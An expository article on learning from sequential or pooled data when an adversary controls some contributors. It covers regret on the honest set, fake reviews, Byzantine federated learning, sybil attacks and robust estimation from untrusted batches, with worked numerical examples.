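# Learning from sequential data when an adversary controls some of the contributors

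## What is the problem, and why does pooling everyone's data not solve it?

Many systems learn from data they cannot check. Shopping sites rank merchants by customer reviews, app makers improve their software with data from millions of phones, and developers train language models on ratings from annotators and members of the public. Some of the people who supply this data may want the system to go wrong. The theory of learning with adversarial contributors concerns how well such a system can still serve the honest contributors.

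An *identity* is an account, device or annotator label under which reports arrive, and one attacker may hold many. The *honest set* H contains the identities that report truthfully and whose outcomes the system should protect, but the system does not know which identities these are. A single attacker, the *adversary*, controls and coordinates every identity outside H. The honest fraction of the N identities is α, and the adversarial fraction is β = 1 − α.

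Fake reviews give a sense of the scale. Trustpilot, a consumer review site, classed 11 per cent of the 70 million reviews it received in 2025 as fake, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Google blocked or removed more than 292 million reviews on its map service that year for breaking its policies, and published more than a billion, according to Samantaray's *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026). These figures count only the reviews that the companies caught, and the number they missed is unknown.

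Platforms try to filter out manipulators using behavioural cues, such as the wording of a review or the age of an account, but a patient manipulator can build an identity that looks ordinary. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, describes sellers who recruit five-star reviewers, often through Facebook, by offering free products or commissions, and who have developed sophisticated ways to evade detection. In his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano (2017) sees filtering as an arms race that system designers have no particular reason to expect to win. He instead looks for algorithms whose guarantees hold in the worst case, where many manipulators coordinate perfectly and know everything about the system. One can also assume weaker attackers, which changes the results.

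### One round in a marketplace

Christiano's running example is an online marketplace that recommends merchants. In each round, a user searches for a product, and the marketplace sees which identity is asking and recommends a merchant. The user buys from that merchant and incurs a *loss*, here a number from 0 for a perfect purchase to 1 for a terrible one. The identity then reports a loss, which is the true one if the identity is honest and whatever suits the adversary if it is adversarial.

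In the basic version of the problem, the report covers every merchant, including those the marketplace did not recommend. This gives the learner more information than it would usually have in practice, since someone who bought from one merchant seldom knows how another would have done. In the harder version, called a *bandit* problem, the learner sees only the chosen merchant's loss.

The order of events matters. Because the marketplace knows who is asking before it chooses, it can recommend different merchants to different identities.

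### Learning from experts when every report is true

Suppose for now that nobody lies. The marketplace is then an ordinary case of online learning, in which a learner makes a decision, sees how it turned out, and makes the next one. The learner has M *experts*, which are fixed rules or advisers whose recommendations it can follow, such as "always recommend merchant A" or "recommend the cheapest merchant with more than fifty sales". In each of T rounds, the learner follows one expert and incurs that expert's loss.

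No learner can be sure of a low total loss, because every merchant might be bad. The standard yardstick is therefore relative. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed expert in hindsight:

regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x)

Here ℓₜ(x) is the loss of expert x in round t, and xₜ is the expert the learner followed. When losses are between 0 and 1, regret is at most T even if the learner never improves. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) therefore treats regret proportional to T as trivial, and *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than T, as the sign that the learner is learning from its mistakes. If regret is sublinear, the average gap to the best expert goes to zero over time.

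An algorithm called *multiplicative weights* achieves this, whereas following the majority of the experts does not, since the majority may be wrong every day. Researchers in game theory, optimisation and machine learning discovered the algorithm independently, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) gives its general form. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After seeing the losses, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × (that expert's loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, an expert that incurs the maximum loss ten times in a row keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. The learner picks at random because an unlucky sequence can force a deterministic learner to make about twice as many mistakes as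 the best expert.

The proof of the guarantee takes only a few lines. Let Φ be the sum of all the weights, which is M at the start. In each round Φ shrinks by a factor of 1 − η × (the learner's expected loss), because the learner's probabilities are exactly the experts' shares of Φ. So after T rounds Φ is at most M·exp(−ηL), where L is the learner's total expected loss. But Φ also cannot be smaller than the weight of the best expert by itself, and that weight is at least (1 − η) to the power L\*, where L\* is the best expert's total loss. Put the two facts together, take logarithms, and for η up to ½ the result is

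L ≤ L\* + ηL\* + (ln M)/η

Since L\* is at most T, setting η = √(ln M / T) makes the regret at most 2√(T ln M), or O(√(T log M)) without the constant. With a thousand experts and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 1,660, or less than 0.02 per round. No algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor against arbitrary losses, a standard result that *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) restates.

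Arora and colleagues assume nothing about the losses except their range, so an adversary who knows the learner's probabilities may choose the losses. The experts can also be anything, as *Robust Online Learning* (2026) emphasises, so the only harm from a few rules written by dishonest merchants is a slightly larger ln M.

### What ten manipulators can do

Multiplicative weights does not protect against manipulators, even though its guarantee allows an adversary to pick the losses. In the standard setting, the learner really suffers the losses the adversary picks, and so would anyone who followed the expert in its place. When a contributor makes a false report, the algorithm instead receives a number that is not a loss anyone suffered.

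Suppose a marketplace has two merchants, A and B, and 100 equally active identities. In one cycle, each identity buys and reports once. Ninety identities are honest, and lose 0.40 with A and 0.50 with B. The other ten work for B, and report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B.

| Reported loss per cycle | Merchant A | Merchant B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 honest identities | 36 | 45 |
| 10 manipulators | 10 | 0 |
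| Pooled total | 46 | 45 |

A learner that pools the reports picks B because its total reported loss is 45 per cycle, compared with 46 for A. But the honest users lose 45 per cycle under B, 9 more than the 36 they would lose under A. That extra loss recurs every cycle for as long as the marketplace runs, and more data only increases the learner's confidence in B. Christiano points out that manipulators' low reported losses can mask a high loss among honest users, so a bound on the total is not much help.

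Suppose multiplicative weights runs on these reports for 1,000 cycles (100,000 rounds), with η from the formula above. By the end, it recommends B with a probability of about 0.93. Its regret on the *reported* losses is about 240, well below the guaranteed bound of 527, but the honest users have lost about 6,900 more than they would have with A.

This damage is limited because each false report can offset at most one unit of honest loss. When all identities are equally active, pooling leaves the honest users with regret of at most 2√(T ln M) + βT. The square-root term becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, but the βT term is linear, and a learner could have linear regret without learning anything. Actual losses can come close to this bound. In the example, honest users lose 0.09 per round once the learner has settled on B, against a ceiling of 0.10.

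With nine manipulators instead of ten, the two merchants would tie at 45. In general, if honest users lose Δ more with B than with A, manipulators who lie as much as they can prevail once their share of the reports exceeds Δ/(1 + Δ). This threshold is about 9.1 per cent for the example's gap of 0.10 and just under 1 per cent for a gap of 0.01, though a smaller gap also means less harm to each honest user.

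Manipulators' influence depends on their share of *reports*, so it grows if they report more often than everyone else. A single manipulator who reports ten times per cycle has as much influence as ten who report once. If all ten manipulators report ten times each, the pooled totals become 136 for A and 45 for B, and 100 false reports outnumber 90 true ones. The adversary can then overturn any honest preference, even one for a merchant who always delivers over one who never does. The marketplace could count each identity's average report once per cycle. That removes the advantage of reporting more often, but it only brings the totals back to 46 and 45, and it gives the attacker a reason to open more accounts.

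The direction of the lie matters too. Had all 100 identities been truthful, the totals would have been 40 for A and 50 for B. If ten manipulators only praise B, its total falls to 45, still above A's 40. If they only attack A, its total rises to 46, still below B's 50. To make B win, they must do both. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for UCB, a bandit algorithm that favours options that might plausibly turn out well. The attacker plants fake data in the learner's history before it starts work. When the option being promoted scores near the bottom of the scale, any attack within a constant factor of the smallest possible must devote a lasting share of its manipulation to praising that option.

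Other learning algorithms fail similarly. Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider (2020) show in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* that ranking algorithms which are optimal among real customers may settle on very poor rankings when some customers are fake, though they also design algorithms that avoid this. Bandit learners can be even more fragile. The attacks in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) mislead the learner with a number of fake interactions that grows more slowly than T, and so with a vanishing share of the data. That model doesn't include identities, so the learner cannot notice that the same few accounts keep praising the same merchant.

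### Regret on the honest set

If the total over all rounds is the wrong thing to bound, the natural repair is to count only the rounds that serve honest identities. Write uₜ for the identity that is active in round t. Christiano defines the loss on H and its benchmark as

L(H) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ), over the rounds in which uₜ belongs to H

OPT(H) = minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x), over the same rounds

and *regret on H* is L(H) − OPT(H). The benchmark is the best single expert for H in hindsight. In the marketplace, a learner that always recommends B has L(H) = 45 and OPT(H) = 36 per cycle, so its regret on H is 9, even though its regret on the pooled reports is zero.

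The manipulators' reports no longer count toward the score, and the learner doesn't have to serve the identities that sent them. But the learner still receives these reports and still can't tell which ones they are.

OPT(H) is a demanding benchmark because its expert is chosen in hindsight, with knowledge of H and all the losses. It is also modest, because it gives every honest identity the same expert. If honest users disagree about what makes a good merchant, no single expert suits them all and OPT(H) is high. A learner could then match the benchmark and still leave many of them unhappy.

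The definition does not require the members of H to be honest. Christiano's bounds hold for every subset of identities at once, so H could also be a group of people who happen to share a taste. The ten manipulators form a subset too, and according to their reports, B is the best expert for them. Because the learner sees who is asking before it chooses, it can recommend A to the other ninety, for whom A is best, and B to the ten, with no regret on either group. A system that must make one choice for everybody cannot do this. The hard part is finding out which identities belong together while the reports are still coming in.

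### Learning alone and pooling with friends

Suppose each identity makes k = T/N decisions. One safe option is for each identity to ignore the others and run multiplicative weights on its own experience, which gives it regret O(√(k log M)). Manipulators can't affect this bound because the identity doesn't use anyone else's reports.

At the other extreme, the honest identities would all know each other, pool their reports and discard everyone else's. They would run one learner for all k|H| of their decisions, where |H| is the number of honest identities. Their joint regret would be O(√(k|H| log M)), or O(√(k log M / |H|)) per honest identity. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) describes this as the best that any collaborative algorithm could achieve.

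After 1,000 cycles of the marketplace example, an honest identity that learned alone would have regret of at most 53. If only the 90 honest identities pooled their data, its share of the regret would be at most 5.6. When all 100 pool their data, its regret is about 76, so it does worse than if it had learned alone.

Learning alone still works poorly for most users. With a thousand experts to choose from, a user who makes ten purchases is guaranteed a regret of at most 17, which is no help because the total loss over ten purchases cannot exceed 10. Such a user needs to learn from other people's experience without knowing whom to trust. Christiano shows that this is possible, with an extra regret per identity that grows more slowly than k.

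## How are honest and adversarial contributors modelled?

Christiano's result holds for one definition of an honest user and one kind of attacker. Other researchers define both differently, so their theorems can seem to contradict his, or each other, until one compares the assumptions. A simple example for comparing them is a system with 100 accounts, where one attacker holds 20 and 80 honest people hold one each, so β = 0.2.

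### Who counts as honest

The most common assumption is that a fixed majority of contributors is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) applies it to federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data. Each device computes how the model should change to fit its own data and sends that change to a central server. Some devices are *Byzantine*, which means that they may send any message. They can also collude, and may know the state of every other device. The server doesn't know which devices are Byzantine, but it can rely on them being a minority and on the same devices being Byzantine throughout.

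Algorithms often need the bound on β, as the proofs do. The *trimmed mean*, for example, discards the q largest and q smallest reports and averages the rest, so its designer must choose q. Suppose 20 of 100 contributors are adversarial. With q = 20, every remaining report lies within the range of the honest reports, whatever the attacker sends. With q = 10, ten arbitrarily large false reports can remain. A cautious choice of q = 40 would discard 80 of the 100 reports. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the server has only a rough upper estimate of the number of attackers, which is probably the most a real system could have.

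An attacker with half the accounts could invent a second population as plausible as the real one. When honest data may be in the minority, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore requires only that the learner return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. If only 20 of the 100 accounts were honest, the attacker could arrange the other 80 into four equally plausible groups of 20, and the list would need five entries. The learner could then use a few hand-checked reports to pick out the accurate answer.

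Christiano's guarantee covers every subset H of accounts at once, whatever its size, but it is stronger for larger subsets. The extra regret per member is roughly √(kβ), up to a constant factor, where β counts everyone outside H. For accounts that make 1,000 decisions each, √(kβ) is about 14 if H is the 80 honest people, and about 28 if H is a group of 20 who share an unusual taste. A minority can get a guarantee despite the limit of one half because a marketplace can give different accounts different recommendations, whereas an estimate of an average has to be one number.

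### What the attacker knows, and when it decides

Christiano's worst-case attacker knows everything about the system. A weaker attacker has to choose its attack in advance. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares the two for learners that draw a sample of data from an unchanging source. An *oblivious* attacker distorts the source before anyone draws the sample, for instance by turning one good review in five into a bad one. An *adaptive* attacker first reads all 100 reviews in the sample, then replaces the 20 whose loss does the most harm.

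Blanc and Valiant prove that a larger sample can cancel this advantage. Any algorithm that works on n reports against an oblivious attacker can also withstand an adaptive one if it runs on n reports picked at random from a much larger sample, after the attacker has corrupted its share. The attacker can't tell which reports the algorithm will use, so choosing carefully which ones to corrupt helps it little. The larger sample needs on the order of n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴ reports, where d is the number of values a report could take after corruption and ε is the acceptable difference in the algorithm's behaviour. For n = 100, the n⁴ alone is 100 million, so the theorem is more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a method for a marketplace.

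For some problems, any learner needs more data against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. Suppose a learner wants to estimate how many different values a source produces, out of a million possible ones, and the values it produces are equally likely. If an oblivious attacker deletes some of the data, about 1,000 samples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the attacker is adaptive, about a million are needed, because the learner estimates the number of values from how often they repeat, and the attacker can delete the repeats. The gap can be infinite when reports can take infinitely many values. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a problem, which it describes as somewhat contrived, that a learner can solve when an oblivious attacker adds false data but that no amount of data solves when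 the attacker is adaptive.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction for whole accounts. Its *fixed-set* attacker controls the same 20 accounts whatever the data turn out to be, as a hacker might. Its *flexible-set* attacker looks at all 100 datasets before choosing which 20 to replace, so it can remove the honest ones that contradict it most clearly. A guarantee against the flexible-set attacker has to hold for every possible choice of 20 accounts. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ such choices, but this number usually enters the error bound only through its natural logarithm, which is about 48.

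Over many rounds, an adaptive attacker can also respond to what the learner does. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that uses multiplicative weights to average two experts' yes-or-no predictions. One expert is honest but fallible, and the other knows the truth and wants the system to fail. If the malicious expert must fix its whole plan in advance, lying every time does nearly as much damage as the best possible plan. But a constant liar soon loses influence. If the system halves an expert's weight after each error, then each time the honest expert contradicts the liar, the liar's share of the total weight falls, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. Its lies therefore add less than 1.3 in total to the expected loss, however long the system runs. A malicious expert that can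 watch the weights has a more complicated best policy, which the paper shows how to compute.

This system receives the true outcome after every round, so it can penalize contributors who lie. A marketplace usually can't do this, because a contributor's report is the only evidence of how a purchase went.

Attackers can also mix lies with the truth. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained to recognise unsafe messages using labels from simulated users. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time in the main experiment. The classifier's error rate was 31 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when everyone was a helper. Rejecting all data from users who often disagreed with a model's predictions reduced the error rate only to 23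 per cent. Also removing individual suspicious labels from the remaining users reduced it to 12 per cent.

In Christiano's model, an account that lies one time in five is outside the honest set H, just like one that always lies. The guarantee holds no matter how often such accounts lie, but it doesn't get stronger when the learner uses their true reports.

### What the attacker can spend

A limit on the number of hostile accounts does not restrict the attacker in any other way. Dong and colleagues let Byzantine participants corrupt every message they send. If up to 20 of 100 accounts are hostile and each account reports once per cycle, the attacker can send up to 20,000 false reports over 1,000 cycles.

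A limit on the number of false reports, by contrast, does not depend on who sent them. If the attacker's 20 accounts report ten times as often as the other 80, they send 200 of every 280 reports, or 71 per cent. A theorem that tolerates only a minority of false reports then no longer applies, although the attacker holds only 20 per cent of the accounts. Conversely, an attacker who tampers with one report from each of the 100 accounts corrupts very little data, but no account is then wholly truthful, so H is empty and a guarantee for H covers no accounts.

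Another approach limits the total size of the lies. In *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, the true losses are random draws from an unchanging distribution, and the best expert beats every other by at least Δ on average. An attacker alters the losses the learner sees, by at most C in total, and the learner does not know C. A version of multiplicative weights then has regret of order (log M)/Δ + C, however many rounds it plays. With two merchants and a gap of 0.10, this regret bound is about 27, ignoring the constant factor, if each of the 20 hostile accounts lies once. If they lie in every one of 1,000 cycles, C can reach 20,000, which is a fifth of all the rounds. The model is therefore useful against an attacker who will run out of money or get caught, but offers little protection against one who persists.

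*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) proves a bound of order (log M)/Δ + √(C(log M)/Δ) for the same situation. With C = 20,000, that is about 380. This bound is much smaller than one of order C mostly because it measures regret on the losses after the attacker has changed them. That is the right measure if the attacker spoils the experts' actual advice, so that whoever follows it really suffers the changed losses. If the attacker only misinforms the learner, as a false review does, the true losses matter, and the bound goes back to order C.

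### What an account costs

A limit on β gives little protection if the attacker can open unlimited accounts. An attacker's extra fake identities are called *sybils*, after *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which studied networks of computers that store data and run calculations for one another. In such a network, a computer's only information about the others comes from their messages. Unless a trusted authority certifies that each party has one identity, the only direct way for two accounts to show that they belong to different parties is to do something that one party could not do alone. The network might ask each account to reply within a short time, store a large amount of data that can't be compressed, or solve a computing puzzle before a deadline.

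Douceur proves four results about such tests, and each has a simple form in the case of 100 accounts:

- The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest party to pass. An attacker with 20 times that party's resources can therefore pass it 20 times over, and hold 20 accounts.
- The network has to test all accounts at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass one test, free its computer, and pass the next under another name, without limit. Storage is a partial exception, because the network can keep asking to see pieces of the stored data.
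- Vouching makes things worse. If four existing accounts can admit a new one, an attacker with five times the minimum resources can obtain four accounts honestly, as far as the test can tell, and then use them to vouch for any number of others.
- Even an attacker no stronger than the weakest honest party can exploit poor timing. If the 80 honest members test newcomers at different times, it can divide them into 20 groups of four and pass each group's test under a different name. Every name then has four honest vouchers, and the attacker has 20 accounts.

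If each dishonest party can pass as g identities, a system that tolerates a share φ of bad identities tolerates only a share φ/g of bad parties. With φ = ½ and g = 20, that is 2.5 per cent. In the running case, the attacker is one party out of 81 but holds 20 of the 100 accounts, and it needs only 60 more to hold 80 out of 160. So β depends on the price of an account at least as much as on how many people are dishonest.

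Douceur concludes that resource tests would work only if all parties had nearly equal resources and tested every account simultaneously, which is unrealistic in a large network. Many systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, one storage network he discusses identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Later researchers have looked for weaker protections that limit the damage from sybils without preventing them.

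### The models side by side

The table applies each model to the same 100 accounts.

| Model | What is limited | What is unknown | What is protected | The case of 20 hostile accounts in 100 | Representative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine minority | β, to below ½, and the differences among honest accounts | Which accounts are hostile | Average loss of the honest accounts | The model applies, and the 20 may send anything in every round | Karimireddy and colleagues |
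| Flexible-set attacker | Share of datasets replaced, to below ½ | Which datasets are false | Accuracy on the honest accounts' kind of data | The attacker reads all 100 datasets, then replaces 20 | Konstantinov and colleagues |
| Possible honest minority | α, from below | Which reports are true | One accurate answer on a short list | One answer can be enough; with 20 honest and 80 hostile, the list may need five | Charikar and colleagues |
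| False-report budget | Share of reports altered | Which reports are false | The result computed from the sample | 20 per cent of reports if all accounts are equally active, 71 per cent if the attacker's are ten times as active | Blanc and Valiant |
| Total corruption | C, the summed size of the changes | C, and which rounds it affects | Regret on the true losses | C can grow by 20 per cycle | *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* |
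| Every subset at once | Nothing in advance, but the bound weakens as H shrinks | H | Regret on H, for every H | The guarantee covers the 80, the 20 and any other group | Christiano |
| Sybil attack | The attacker's resources | How many parties are behind the accounts | The rule of one account per party | One party in 81 holds 20 accounts and may open more | Douceur |

### When an honest user looks like an attacker

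The Byzantine model limits how much honest accounts can differ because the learner may otherwise be unable to tell an unusual honest user from a hostile one. Suppose each of the 100 accounts sends 0 if its user prefers merchant A and 1 if its user prefers merchant B, and the system tries to estimate the average among honest accounts. Eighty accounts send 0 and 20 send 1.

Suppose 80 accounts send 0, 20 send 1 to indicate that they prefer B, and an attacker controls 20 of the 100 accounts. If the attacker controls the accounts that sent 1, the honest average is 0. If it controls 20 of the accounts that sent 0, the people who sent 1 really do prefer B, and the honest average is 20/80, or 0.25. The system receives the same reports in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Answering 0 may ignore the preferences of a quarter of the honest users, while answering 0.25 may give the attacker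 what it wants. The smallest error the system can guarantee is 0.125, by answering halfway between, and no statistical method can improve on this.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a general version of this limit. If a rule for combining reports always has a squared error of at most κ times the variance among the honest reports, then κ must be at least β/(1 − 2β), which is one third when β = 0.2. The example reaches this limit exactly, because if the honest average is 0.25, the honest reports have a variance of 0.1875 and a rule that outputs 0 has a squared error of 0.0625. The error can therefore be large whenever honest accounts differ a lot, and *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless those differences are bounded.

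The problem can appear even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues used 20 honest devices to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. The devices held very different data, and some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging gave 98.8 per cent accuracy. Taking the median of each coordinate, a standard defence against attackers, gave 80.4 per cent, because the model learned the common digits and ignored the rare ones.

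They then designed an attack that exploits this weakness. In a test with 25 devices, five hostile ones (again 20 per cent) all copied the messages of a single honest device. No filter could have recognised the copied messages as false, because an honest device had sent each one. When data varied between devices, accuracy was 92.7 per cent with plain averaging, 64.3 per cent with the median, and 37.3 per cent with Krum, a rule that picks the message closest to its neighbours. When all the devices had similar data, every rule stayed above 90 per cent under the same attack. One defence, which caps how far any single message can shift the result, reached 91.5 per cent on the varied data.

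A robust rule can also be unnecessary if the attacker is weak enough. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can only falsify the labels of their own training data. When honest data vary enough, the plain mean has an error of the best possible order, and robust rules do not always beat it.

Tests for outliers tend to penalise honest people with unusual data. Other defences look for accounts that are too much alike. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes one of these, FoolsGold, which assumes that one attacker's sybils all push the model in nearly the same direction. It gives less weight to accounts whose past updates closely resemble each other. But honest accounts with ordinary data can resemble each other too, so FoolsGold needs an extra correction to avoid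 penalising them.

Filtering can do more harm than leaving the false data in. Ju and colleagues also simulated trolls who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. A filter that removed labels a model disagreed with found 12 per cent of the trolls' examples, and 71 per cent of what it flagged came from helpers. The classifier's error rose from 21 per cent without the filter to 31 per cent with it.

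If a guarantee holds for every subset of contributors, the learner doesn't have to decide who is honest. The marketplace can serve the 20 accounts that prefer B separately. If an attacker owns those accounts, this gives the attacker little influence over anyone else. However, the marketplace has to know which account sent each report.

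## How much does it help to know who sent each report?

Suppose a merchant satisfies half of its customers, and a marketplace estimates this rate from 100 accounts. Each account sends 100 reports, where 1 means satisfied and 0 means dissatisfied. An attacker controls 10 of the accounts, so β = 0.1, and all 1,000 of its reports are 1s.

If the reports arrive without their senders' identities, the marketplace sees only that 55 per cent of them are 1s. Even if it knows β, it can't determine the true rate, which could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if every false report is a 1, to 61 per cent, if every false report is a 0. The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error, but it may still be wrong by 5.6 percentage points, however many reports arrive. In general this unavoidable error is β/(2(1 − β)), which is of order β.

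Now suppose each report carries the name of its account. An honest account sends about 50 ones, with a standard deviation of 5, so ten accounts that each send 100 ones are obvious. To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep each account within the ordinary range, at perhaps 60 ones. The ten accounts then raise the overall average only from 0.50 to 0.51.

That shift of 0.01 equals β/√k. Chance alone moves an honest account's average by an amount of order 1/√k, so the attacker can push the averages of its own accounts about that far without standing out. Because the attacker controls only a share β of all accounts, the effect on the overall average is smaller by a factor of β.

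### Learning from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant (2017) made this argument precise in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their example is a company that wants to learn which words people mean when they mistype on their phones. No one person types enough to provide the answer, people's typing habits differ a little, and a few people may send false data to embarrass the company. In the model, each source sends a batch of k samples. Each honest source's distribution lies within a distance η of the target. A fraction β of the batches may contain anything, and the attacker can read the honest batches before writing its own. They show how to recover the target with an error of order η + β/√k. Ignoring constants, if η = 0, β = 0.1 and k = 100, the error is about 0.01, compared with about 0.1 for samples not labelled by source.

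They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. The proof constructs two situations that produce indistinguishable data. For β = 0.1 and k = 100, the merchant satisfies 49.65 per cent of customers in one and 50.35 per cent in the other. The typical number of ones in an honest batch differs by only 0.7, against a standard deviation of 5, so the two distributions of honest batches overlap by about 94 per cent. The attacker writes a tenth of all batches, which is enough to hide the remaining difference. In each situation it sends the kinds of batch that are more common in the other, until the totals match exactly. With twice as many samples per source, the two satisfaction rates would have to be closer by a factor of √2 for this to work, which is why √k appears in the bound.

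The formula implies that labels don't help when k = 1, because you can't tell from a single report of 0 or 1 whether its sender is ordinary. It also implies that longer histories can't remove the error caused by real differences between honest people, because η does not shrink as k grows.

Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm is not practical. It covers only β below 1/900, and it separately estimates the probability of every possible set of outcomes, of which there are about 10⁶⁰ when there are 200 outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, found a fast algorithm that works for β up to 0.4 and has an error of order β√(log(1/β)/k). It relies on the fact that chance determines how much honest accounts should vary. If the accounts' frequencies for some set of outcomes vary more than chance would produce, an attacker has probably distorted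 them. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Search for a set of outcomes where this excess variation is large. An approximation method finds one with at least 56 per cent of the largest excess, without checking every set.
2. Give each account a score for that set. Accounts near the median score zero, and the others score the square of their distance from it.
3. Delete accounts at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low. Each deletion hits a hostile account with a probability of at least 95 per cent.
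4. Repeat until no set shows a large excess, then average the remaining accounts.

The constant in the theorem is 100, so for β = 0.1 and k = 100 the proved bound on the error is at least 1.5, when the largest possible error is 2. Each account would need to send tens of thousands of reports to bring the bound down to 0.1. The algorithm did far better in simulations with 1,000 reports per account and 200 outcomes. It recovered the target accurately even with 49 per cent of accounts hostile, and with fewer hostile accounts its error was close to that of an oracle that ignored every hostile account. Jain and Orlitsky tried false data at various distances from the truth and reported the results for the most harmful distance, but a cleverer attack might do more damage. The method also needs many accounts, about n/β² for n outcomes according to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted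 Batches* (2020). That is 20,000 when n = 200 and β = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Learning a rule from many sources

Most systems need a rule that predicts something, such as whether a message is unsafe, and not just a table of frequencies. Konstantinov and colleagues show that knowing which account sent each report helps here too. Their learner compares the accounts' datasets in pairs and treats two as close if every rule under consideration has nearly the same average loss on both. It keeps an account if its dataset is close to those of at least half of the other accounts, then trains on the data from all the accounts it keeps. Since most accounts are honest, any account it keeps must be close to at least one honest account, so it can do little harm even if it is hostile. The learner doesn't need to know β.

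Against an attacker who controls a fixed set of accounts, the resulting rule is worse than the best one by an amount of order

1/√(αNk) + β/√k

The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the extra error from not knowing which data are honest. The table omits constants and logarithms and sets β to 0.1.

| Accounts | Reports per account | Error from limited honest data | Error from the attack | Total | Error of one honest account alone |
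|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

In every row, an honest account does much better by sharing its data than by learning alone, despite the attacker. The last two rows contain the same million reports, but the error is about five times smaller when they come from fewer accounts with longer histories. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that some difference of this kind is unavoidable. For any learner, there are cases where the error exceeds β/(8k) with a probability of more than 1/20, no matter how many accounts there are. Their method achieves β/√k, well above this lower bound, so the exact error an attacker can force is unsettled, but only longer histories can bring it to zero.

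The account labels themselves help the learner in this model, not just the limits on the attacker, which has to corrupt whole accounts and can't pick out the most useful reports. Konstantinov and colleagues show this by keeping the same attacker but letting the learner merge all the data before training. For β = 0.1, there are then cases where some rule is perfect but the learner's error exceeds 1.4 per cent with a probability of more than 1/20, however much data it has. The analysis covers what is statistically possible and ignores computing time. To compare two accounts, the learner has to find the rule on which their losses differ most, which can be very slow for a complicated family of rules.

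### When half the accounts are hostile

All these results assume an honest majority. Suppose instead that reports from 50 accounts indicate that a merchant satisfies 20 per cent of customers, and reports from the other 50 indicate 80 per cent. Either group could be the honest one, so any single estimate is wrong by at least 30 percentage points in one of the two cases. If reports can take any value, the attacker can make the error as large as it likes. Knowing which account sent each report doesn't help, even with longer histories, because the hostile accounts can be as consistent as the honest ones.

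Charikar and colleagues avoid this problem with their short list of answers. This works because false reports that resemble honest ones can bias an answer only slightly, and those that look very different form their own cluster, which only adds an entry to the list.

If each report consists of d numbers, a fraction α of the reports are honest, and the honest reports have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the learner can produce a list of about 1/α estimates that includes one within a distance of order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the honest average. When a fifth of the reports are honest, this distance is about 3.4σ, ignoring the constant. The bound does not depend on d, whereas a typical honest report lies about σ√d from the average, or 100σ when d is 10,000. Knowing who sent each report would improve the accuracy but not shorten the list. Averaging each account's k reports first reduces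 the spread between honest accounts by a factor of √k, so with 100 independent reports per account the error falls from 3.4σ to 0.34σ.

Charikar and colleagues use the term *semi-verified learning* for choosing from the list with a few hand-checked, or verified, reports. About log m verified reports should be enough to choose among m candidates, and for some problems one is enough. The verified reports must come from the honest population, since reports from an unusual group could lead the learner to choose the wrong entry. The choice also can't be more accurate than the best entry on the list. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, which made semi-verified learners inaccurate too.

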